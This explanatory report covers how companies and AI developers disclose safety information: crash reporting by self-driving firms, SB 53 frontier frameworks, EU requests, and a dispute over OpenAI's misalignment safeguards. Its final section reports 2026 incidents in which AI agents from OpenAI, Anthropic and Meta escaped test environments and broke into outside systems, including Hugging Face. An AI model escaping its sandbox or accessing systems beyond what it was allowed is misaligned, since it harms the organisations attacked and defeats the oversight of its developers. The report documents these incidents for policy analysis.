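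A posted result may still be wrong. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with papers on late-stage trials that leading journals had published in 2016 and early 2017, and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. Some discrepancies may be trivial, and the error may be in the paper, so the share of registry entries that were wrong could be lower than 74%. But when the two accounts differ, at least one must be wrong or incomplete, and a doctor who reads only one can't see the discrepancy.

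### Reports with little in them

Almost every company covered by the conflict-minerals rule files a report, but many reports lack the information Congress wanted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined a random sample of the reports that 1,321 companies filed in 2014, the first year of reporting. It estimated that 99% of the companies had asked where their minerals came from. But 67% couldn't determine whether the minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, and none could say whether the minerals had financed armed groups.

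The reports improved from 2014 to 2015 but only slightly after that. GAO estimated that in 2014, 30% of companies could say after their initial inquiry whether their minerals came from the region. That share rose to 49% in 2015 but only to 56% in 2018. We can't tell from the sample how many of the other companies had tried hard to find out. Smelters mix tin from many mines, so some companies probably couldn't trace theirs. But companies also had less reason to try after the 2014 court ruling and the 2017 change in enforcement.

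Hospitals have less excuse for gaps, because they set or negotiate the prices they must publish. Since January 2021, US hospitals have had to post a data file with their prices, including the rates they negotiate with each insurer, and show the prices of common services in a form patients can use. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services checked a random sample of 100 hospitals and reported in November 2024 that 37 had broken at least one of these requirements. After weighting the sample to represent all 5,879 hospitals, the inspector general estimated that 46% had done so. Most failures involved the data file, which researchers and employers need in order to compare hospitals.

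The advocacy group PatientRightsAdvocate.org published a much lower estimate the same month, judging only 21% of the 2,000 hospitals it reviewed fully compliant. The group campaigns for price transparency and reads the rule strictly, and hospital associations dispute its methods. The two estimates differ partly because of a dispute over what the rule requires. A hospital that posts a file with many prices missing complies if it only has to post a file, but not if a patient must be able to find the price of a knee operation.

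### The Gujarat audit experiment

An outside auditor should catch inaccurate reports, but an auditor the company hires has a reason not to. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Gujarat required highly polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Auditors could expect to lose a client if they reported high emissions, and they could save money by making up a good result instead of taking a measurement.

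The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

| Feature | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Checks on the auditor | Little or none | Independent engineers measured a random sample again |
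| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

The researchers used the repeat measurements, or back-checks, to compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose them to make plants appear compliant.

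Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Those who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. They could measure correctly when they had a reason to, which is strong evidence that incompetence and poor equipment did not cause the false readings under the old system.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The largest polluters made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity for serious violations.

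The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. If auditors had been randomly assigned but not back-checked, they might have been independent and still invented readings to save money. Back-checks without central payment might have made auditors more careful but left them dependent on the plants.

### Would it work on more sophisticated companies?

The lesson about how auditors are paid applies best to frontier AI. In any industry, an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to please the client. Illinois's AI law bars a developer from tying an auditor's pay to the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. The Gujarat results suggest that a state agency should assign the auditor and pay it from a fund that developers pay into.

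Back-checks are harder to copy for drugs and AI models. In Gujarat, another engineer could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a fixed legal limit. Checking a company's claim that a drug is safe, or that an AI model couldn't help someone make a weapon, requires access to the company's data or the model. It also requires judgment, so honest experts may disagree. A regulator could still check details that different experts could confirm, such as whether the company ran a test, which version of the product it tested and what score that version got.

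Random assignment also requires a pool of auditors who can do the same job. If most experts work for the companies or hope to, a random draw may still pick someone with a conflict of interest. If a company writes its own safety standard, even an honest auditor can only check whether the company met it.

Finally, a technically skilled company may be able to control what an honest auditor sees. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and pollute less during it. The laboratories measured correctly, but on the road the cars emitted many times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the difference by measuring the exhaust while driving. An auditor of such a company needs to be free to choose when and how to test, as well as to report the result.

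## How have self-driving car developers reported crashes?

Self-driving car developers have the longest record of mandatory incident reporting of any AI developers. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required them to report crashes on a standard form and has published most of their answers, so anyone can compare how companies answer the same questions.

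### The Standing General Order

NHTSA imposed the duty through its Standing General Order, which it has amended three times. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in the robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road at all times.

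The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), leaves little room for several common disputes over scope. It names the companies that must report, so none of them can claim to be too small. They must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control back to the driver a second before impact.

The reporting deadline runs from the day a company has "notice" of a crash. Notice can come from a lawsuit, a news report or a customer's complaint, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. This leaves less room for delay than SB 53, whose deadline runs from "discovering" an incident.

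A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or is taken to the hospital, an air bag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For automated driving systems, it must also report within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and must report many lesser crashes monthly. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

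### What the 2025 amendment relaxed

In December 2024 President Trump's transition team recommended dropping the crash-reporting requirement, according to a document seen by Reuters and described in Carrier Management (2024). Tesla, which had filed most of the reports, opposed the requirement. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million helping Trump win the election.

NHTSA kept the order but loosened it from June 16, 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* sets out the main changes:

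| Subject | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update if there is important new information |
| Level 2 crash in which a vehicle needs towing | Reportable | Not reportable on that ground alone |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | All reportable | Reportable if damage should exceed $1,000, or if the company's vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |
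| Month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | No filing |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless others have different information |

NHTSA estimates that the changes cut companies' paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. It said the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own officials often didn't follow up for several days, which is a good reason for the longer deadline. The agency also cited comments from "interested stakeholders", and Ballard Spahr (2023), a law firm, reports that the previous amendment had adopted some changes the industry wanted. But the transition team had asked for repeal, so we can't tell from the final text how much its recommendation mattered.

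Two of the changes remove more information than the new deadline does. If a driver-assistance system steers a car into a barrier and the car needs towing, the company no longer has to report the crash unless it meets another trigger. The end of the monthly confirmations also makes it harder to tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or hid one. Previously, a company that hid a crash had to state that it had nothing to report, which exposed it to a penalty for lying.

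### What the counts can't show

By January 2025 Tesla had reported over 1,600 crashes, more than four out of five of all reported crashes involving driver assistance, according to NPR (2025). *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) puts Tesla's total at nearly 4,000, about 85% of the industry's reports. The two counts may use different definitions, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of growth.

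Tesla's large share of reported crashes doesn't show that its systems are more dangerous. Companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* adds that some manufacturers receive data from their cars almost immediately, while others may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts them.

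The order doesn't require a company to collect more data, so a carmaker that knows less about its cars will have less to report. Suppose that two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives data from its cars and learns of 95, while the other relies on customers and learns of 20. Both can comply fully, yet the first will appear almost five times as dangerous.

### The same form, filled in differently

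NHTSA allows companies to claim confidentiality for only three answers on the form: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. A company must bracket the specific words in the narrative that it considers confidential and send a letter justifying the claim. NHTSA asks companies to keep these claims narrow. But the agency withholds any properly claimed information until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid, so a broad claim can keep a narrative secret until then.

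According to Lambert, Tesla has claimed confidentiality for all three answers on virtually all its driver-assistance reports, including 99.9% of the narratives. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs. Tesla made the same claims in its reports on its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, while Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and the other operators of automated driving systems published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress and that it would "suffer financial harm".

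In May 2026, Tesla refiled its robotaxi crash reports without the redactions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces the narratives, which cover July 2025 to March 2026. In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, which was stationary in six of them. In another, a dog ran into the road. In six, the Tesla hit a parked vehicle or an object, such as a metal chain or an electrical pole, while the automated system was driving.

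The narratives show that remote operators were driving in the other two crashes. In July 2025, a Tesla's software had stopped, and a remote operator then took over and drove the car up a curb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade. Both crashes are evidence about Tesla's human backup, but someone reading only the unredacted boxes would have no reason to investigate it and would probably have blamed the software for the July crash.

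Most of the redacted narratives were therefore fairly harmless to Tesla, and some cleared its software. This doesn't fit the theory that companies stay silent only when they have bad news. Tesla may have had other reasons for secrecy, or it may have applied one policy to every report. Electrek, which had criticized the redactions, noted that publishing the narratives earlier would have improved the program's reputation.

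Tesla hasn't done the same for its far more numerous driver-assistance reports. In September 2026 Lambert, who edits Electrek, was still trying to identify fatal crashes in them by matching the city, month, vehicle and time with local news stories. The other large carmakers publish their narratives, which suggests that an ordinary account of a crash needn't reveal a trade secret. Some of Tesla's accounts may contain technical details that deserve protection, but Tesla could use the brackets on the form to hide those and publish the rest.

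### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting on August 19, 2025, after finding that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. At the time, companies had to report crashes within one or five days of learning about them. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal (2025).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter from the following month, lists 123 potentially late reports. Many of their reference numbers are consecutive, which suggests that Tesla filed them in batches. That would fit Tesla's explanation, since a company that repairs a data fault would probably find many missed crashes at once. But Tesla may have learned of some of the crashes in other ways. NHTSA had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot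 or Full Self-Driving engaged, and that Tesla never reported them. It asked Tesla to list any such crashes and to give the date it first had notice of each crash it reported late.

At $27,874 a day, the penalty for one report that is 90 days late could be about $2.5 million. If NHTSA treated all 123 reports as one related series, the penalties would reach the $139 million maximum at an average delay of about 41 days.

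In November 2025 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep parts of its response confidential "in perpetuity", so the public may never see its full explanation. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) says these parts reveal how its cars transmit data and how it identifies and investigates incidents. Competitors might well find that information useful, but outsiders would need it to judge whether Tesla's system for finding crashes works.

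### The Cruise report

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, withheld information from the regulator. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet, according to Local News Matters' *Cruise fined 500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024).

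Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day and played them a video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said it had seen only the part up to the car's first stop, while Cruise maintained it had shown the whole recording. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video properly and that Cruise staff hadn't pointed out the dragging.

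The written report that Cruise then sent to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Another driver had caused the first collision, so the dragging was the part of the crash for which Cruise's car was most clearly responsible. Someone who read only the report would have thought the car hit a woman thrown in front of it and then stopped.

The penalties came from several authorities:

- On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing both safety and misrepresentation. Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle a case before the state's Public Utilities Commission.
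- In September 2024 NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years, during which Cruise had to cooperate and file annual reports. They gave it credit for investigating itself promptly.

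The two federal penalties, totaling $2 million, were for what Cruise told officials, not for how its car had driven. The suspension probably cost Cruise much more, because it stopped the company's driverless service in the state. But the DMV also had safety concerns and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had given a complete report.

Tesla's redactions keep crash details from the public, but NHTSA receives the full narratives and can investigate. Cruise misled the agency as well as the public when it left out the dragging. It also took a considerable risk of being found out, because the crash happened on a city street and the car had recorded it.

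### Waymo's permit file

Waymo publishes detailed accounts of its crashes but has gone to court to protect information about its methods. In early 2021 it applied to the California DMV for a permit to deploy its cars and marked parts of the application confidential. That October the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the file under the state's public records law. Waymo supplied a redacted copy and agreed to release some of the redacted passages after the requester objected. The DMV said it would release everything unless a court ordered otherwise, so Waymo sued in January 2022.

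Waymo wanted to withhold details of how its cars handle certain conditions, how its emergency backup works, and how it assesses and responds to collisions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo sues the California DMV to keep driverless crash data secret* (2022). The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that Waymo warned of "a chilling effect across the industry", because developers would hesitate to invest in California if the state released their trade secrets.

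Waymo won a preliminary injunction on February 22 in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (Sacramento County Superior Court, 2022). The judge found that the company was very likely to win the case and would suffer great harm if the file became public. The DMV didn't oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared in court, so the ruling is weak evidence that every redaction protected a real secret. It shows how a company can win when the agency holding its information has no strong interest in publishing it and the person who wants it can't or won't hire a lawyer.

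### Did disengagement counts measure safety?

California also required companies testing self-driving cars to report "disengagements" every year. These were occasions when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The state published the reports, and journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

Such rankings could easily mislead. A company with one disengagement in 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads would look ten times better than a company with ten over the same distance in a crowded city center, even if the second company's software were better. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble could report more disengagements than one whose drivers waited, so caution could lower a company's ranking.

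By 2020, Waymo and Cruise were both publicly criticizing the measure. They had some of the best figures, which makes their objections more credible than those of a company near the bottom. The counts could still be useful for tracking one company over time, if it kept testing on similar roads and didn't change its instructions to drivers. Descriptions of individual disengagements could also reveal recurring faults. NHTSA's crash data is also a poor basis for comparing companies, but its reporting triggers are harder to manipulate, because a company has little control over whether an air bag inflates or an injured person goes to the hospital.

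## What have frontier AI developers published under the new laws?

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own frontier AI framework, whereas NHTSA gives every carmaker the same crash form. How much the public learns from a framework therefore depends on how precisely the developer writes it.

### The frameworks

Most leading developers already had safety policies to publish. Twelve, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had adopted them voluntarily by the time the research nonprofit METR compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other developers already followed. That fits Oliver's prediction that companies resist a rule less when it matches their own goals.

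On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. It sorts model capabilities into tiers for each risk and describes the company's safeguards and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents.

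xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) followed on December 30. Its opening is almost the same as that of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which the company had last updated in August, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The December version adds a reference to catastrophic risks and a sentence stating that the framework complies with the new law.

The August document describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". That wording did little harm in a voluntary policy, but in a binding one it would leave almost nothing to enforce. If a developer promised in its framework to test every new model on 200 virology questions and to delay the release of any that got more than 120 right, the Attorney General could check whether the developer ran the test and what it did with the result. If the developer promised "appropriate" biological testing, the state would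 have to prove that its tests were inappropriate. If the developer said only that it "may" test, it could skip the test without violating its framework.

xAI revised its framework in June 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) sorts model behavior into three groups: potential for abuse, such as weakness against users who try to bypass safeguards; worrying tendencies, such as deceiving the user; and capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, such as hacking. These groups show what xAI looks for. To hold the company to the framework, a reader also needs to know what result would make it delay or restrict a model.

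OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) says the framework explains how the company's practices align with SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is still the basis for its internal decisions and includes practices that go beyond the law.

Anthropic similarly uses its compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond those requirements or differ from them. This separation lets a company set an ambitious goal without risking a penalty if it falls short, but it also lets the company keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the state can enforce. Voluntary policies are still subject to some legal limits, because SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements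 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute.

Google and Meta easily exceed SB 53's revenue threshold, so whether they need a framework depends on how much computing power they have used, which neither has to publish. Both had policies among the twelve voluntary ones METR identified, but a company can have a voluntary policy without accepting that the law applies to it.

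A company that writes its own framework seldom needs to redact it, because it can describe a sensitive threshold in general terms from the start. This leaves no visible gap and nothing to justify. The number of redactions would therefore be a poor measure of how much companies withhold.

Vague wording may also have an innocent cause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that if every company's framework has the same gap, the technical methods for filling it may be underdeveloped. California could still ask companies to disclose when this is the case. According to *Trust but Verify*, the state still had to decide in November 2026 how detailed the frameworks should be.

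### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to its system card, this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High-rated model without safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported on February 5.

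The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out a set of safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group argued that a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. But OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

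The two readings give different answers for a model that is good at hacking but can't work alone for long, which is how OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex. They give the same answer for a model that has both abilities.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a safety policy. A model that loses track of its work after a few minutes has little opportunity to carry out a plan against its developer, even if it writes hacking tools very well. But OpenAI explained this condition in the system card it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

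Where OpenAI put the explanation also matters legally. A developer must publish and justify a material change to its framework, but not a clarification of what the framework always meant. If companies can add conditions as clarifications, their frameworks will be less binding than they appear.

Even on OpenAI's reading, it had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to accept without seeing the test results, though it doesn't prove that the new model had enough autonomy to require the safeguards.

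OpenAI might also argue that it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High only as a precaution. In the system card, the company wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits" it. This argument wouldn't help much, because OpenAI also wrote in the card that treating the model as High activated "the associated safeguards", and the dispute is about which safeguards those are.

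A later Fortune article (2026) describes the safeguards as being for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use inside the company. If that is right, a regulator would need to know how OpenAI's own staff used the model as well as when customers received it, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

Ambiguity only partly protects a company under SB 53. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable under the circumstances. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption in its text. OpenAI could therefore have a good defense against a claim that it misled the public and still have violated its own framework. A judge might hesitate to penalize a company for breaking an unclear promise, but if unclear promises can't be enforced, companies will have a reason to write them.

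When Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office about the allegation, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders couldn't tell from this reply whether the state had accepted OpenAI's reading or even considered it. According to Fortune, experts again questioned in July 2026 whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards.

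The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. This case supports that criticism, since a small watchdog compared two public documents and a reporter asked OpenAI to explain the difference. They could do so because OpenAI's framework was specific enough for someone to allege a breach.

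### Who signed the European code?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions overreach. Both companies must still comply with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance in another way. Meta may therefore avoid particular measures in the code, but it will have to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are adequate.

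Meta's refusal fits its lobbying on state AI laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through several affiliated groups and argued for federal preemption of state AI laws. But a company's lobbying doesn't reliably predict whether it will file. xAI took no public position on SB 53, according to the same account, and later published a framework under it.

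### The Commission's requests for information

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, about three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but that can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on August 26.

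The Commission sent one set of requests to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. These questions go beyond what SB 53 requires a company to publish. For example, a developer can state how far outside evaluators were involved, as SB 53 requires, without explaining what those evaluators were allowed to examine.

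The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only sketchy training-data summaries or none. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted companies that hadn't published the required form or hadn't answered its informal questions.

It is unclear how binding a first request is. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled it a "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding and says a company that ignores one, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined up to the AI Act's maximum. Euractiv also says companies must answer, but describes a slower process in which the Commission sends a second request and can fine a company that doesn't answer it. On Euractiv's account, a company could gain some time by ignoring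 the first request, though it would also draw attention to itself.

The Commission didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't written to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. Whether a company received a request therefore doesn't show whether it has broken the law or whether the Commission is satisfied with it.

In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organizations. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but notes that her publication hadn't verified it. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office had judged insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover testing because it exempts research. If they are right, a developer could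 withhold what happened during a test even though it must answer questions about the finished model.

### Filings that only regulators read

Outsiders could examine the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because both documents were public. Many of the other documents that the new laws require are not.

| Document | Who receives it | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | Public | What the developer promises, but seldom whether it keeps the promise |
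| SB 53 transparency report | Public | The results the developer chose to summarize |
| SB 53 internal-use risk summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing from the filing itself |
| SB 53 incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized totals, from 2027 |
| Model report under the European code | AI Office | A summary, if the developer publishes one |
| Answer to a Commission request | AI Office | Nothing, unless the Commission or the company publishes it |

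An outsider can't tell from the public documents whether, or how often, a developer has sent California a summary of the risks of its internal models. The public hears nothing whether the developer found no serious risk or made no assessment. Dye's model predicts that companies will withhold bad news in this situation. Only California's officials can notice a missing report, and to do so they would need to know which assessments the developer carried out.

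Confidentiality also makes it impossible to judge whether companies tell regulators more than they tell the public. They may well, as cigarette makers did in Texas. The AI Office was reportedly dissatisfied with OpenAI's and Anthropic's first documents, which suggests that private disclosure can be thin too, but this evidence covers only two companies and one set of incidents.

### Do companies withhold models instead?

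A developer could avoid a disclosure duty by not releasing its model where the duty applies. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* looked for such cases among 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States.

That produced 68 cases, apparently counting the two markets separately. The research institute tentatively attributed 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Each of the 375 models could have been late in either market, so regulation was the likely main cause of a delay in about one in 13 of the 750 possible cases.

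Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier to releasing frontier AI in Europe, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Disclosure duties had little to do with the delays, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) drew the same distinction when GovAI's study came out in June. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The study therefore can't show how companies will behave now that the Commission can.

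The attributions also rely on public sources, including companies' statements about their own delays. A company lobbying against a rule has a reason to blame it for a late product. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four. The study has not gone through formal peer review.

Delays became less common over time. GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market in the first five months of 2026. Developers did limit some models to selected customers, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two. By then, US national security policy may have been a bigger obstacle for European users than European regulation.

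### The transparency index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and effects on users. The average score was 41 out of 100, 17 points lower than the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

About half of that fall may come from the choice of companies. Stanford scored DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and without those four the average would be about 50. Stanford also tightened the criteria for several indicators and added new ones, so a company could lose points without publishing any less.

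The remaining evidence still points to less openness. Of the nine companies that Stanford scored in both years, seven scored lower in the second, including Mistral (down 37 points), Meta (down 29) and OpenAI (down 14). The share of companies contacted by Stanford that agreed to prepare a transparency report for the index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Stricter indicators might have discouraged some companies from taking part, but those companies could still have answered.

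*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) can't show whether the new laws increased disclosure, because scoring finished before October 2025. The European duties had then applied for about two months, regulators had no power to enforce them, and SB 53 wasn't yet in force. Lower scores coincided with the first European duties, but the period is too short to conclude that the duties caused them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) found that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, but it has the same limitation because it used evidence gathered up to November 8, 2025.

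Signatories of the European code tend to score slightly higher on the transparency index, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The code may have made them more open, or companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

A later edition of the index could cover a full year of the new duties, but its scores might not rise even if every developer complied. Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in 2025 for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. SB 53 requires developers to state in a transparency report which languages and types of output a model supports, but not its size or architecture. A developer could publish everything SB 53 requires and still score zero in that part of the index.

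## What did AI developers report when their agents escaped tests?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with little human direction. The best-known case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. California's emergency office said SB 53 didn't require a report on the attack, so the public learned about these incidents from the companies, a victim, journalists and eventually a lawsuit.

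| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model, asked to escape an isolated system, also found a way onto the wider internet | April | By July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic models broke into three outside organizations during tests | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | May | September | Reuters |
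| OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites | June | By November 16 | California's attorney general, if nobody did so earlier |
| OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 for the attack, July 21 for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| An unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site | By July 20 | July 20 | OpenAI |
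| Meta systems gained access to an outside organization's systems | By September | By September | Meta |
| OpenAI agents behaved unexpectedly on websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau | By September | Late September | OpenAI |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the April test and the GitHub post. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports the three break-ins. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, covered the German website and Meta's disclosure.

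The Hugging Face attack has the clearest timeline. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and said so publicly the next day. It also told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A law that relies on developers to report what they discover would therefore have produced no report before then.

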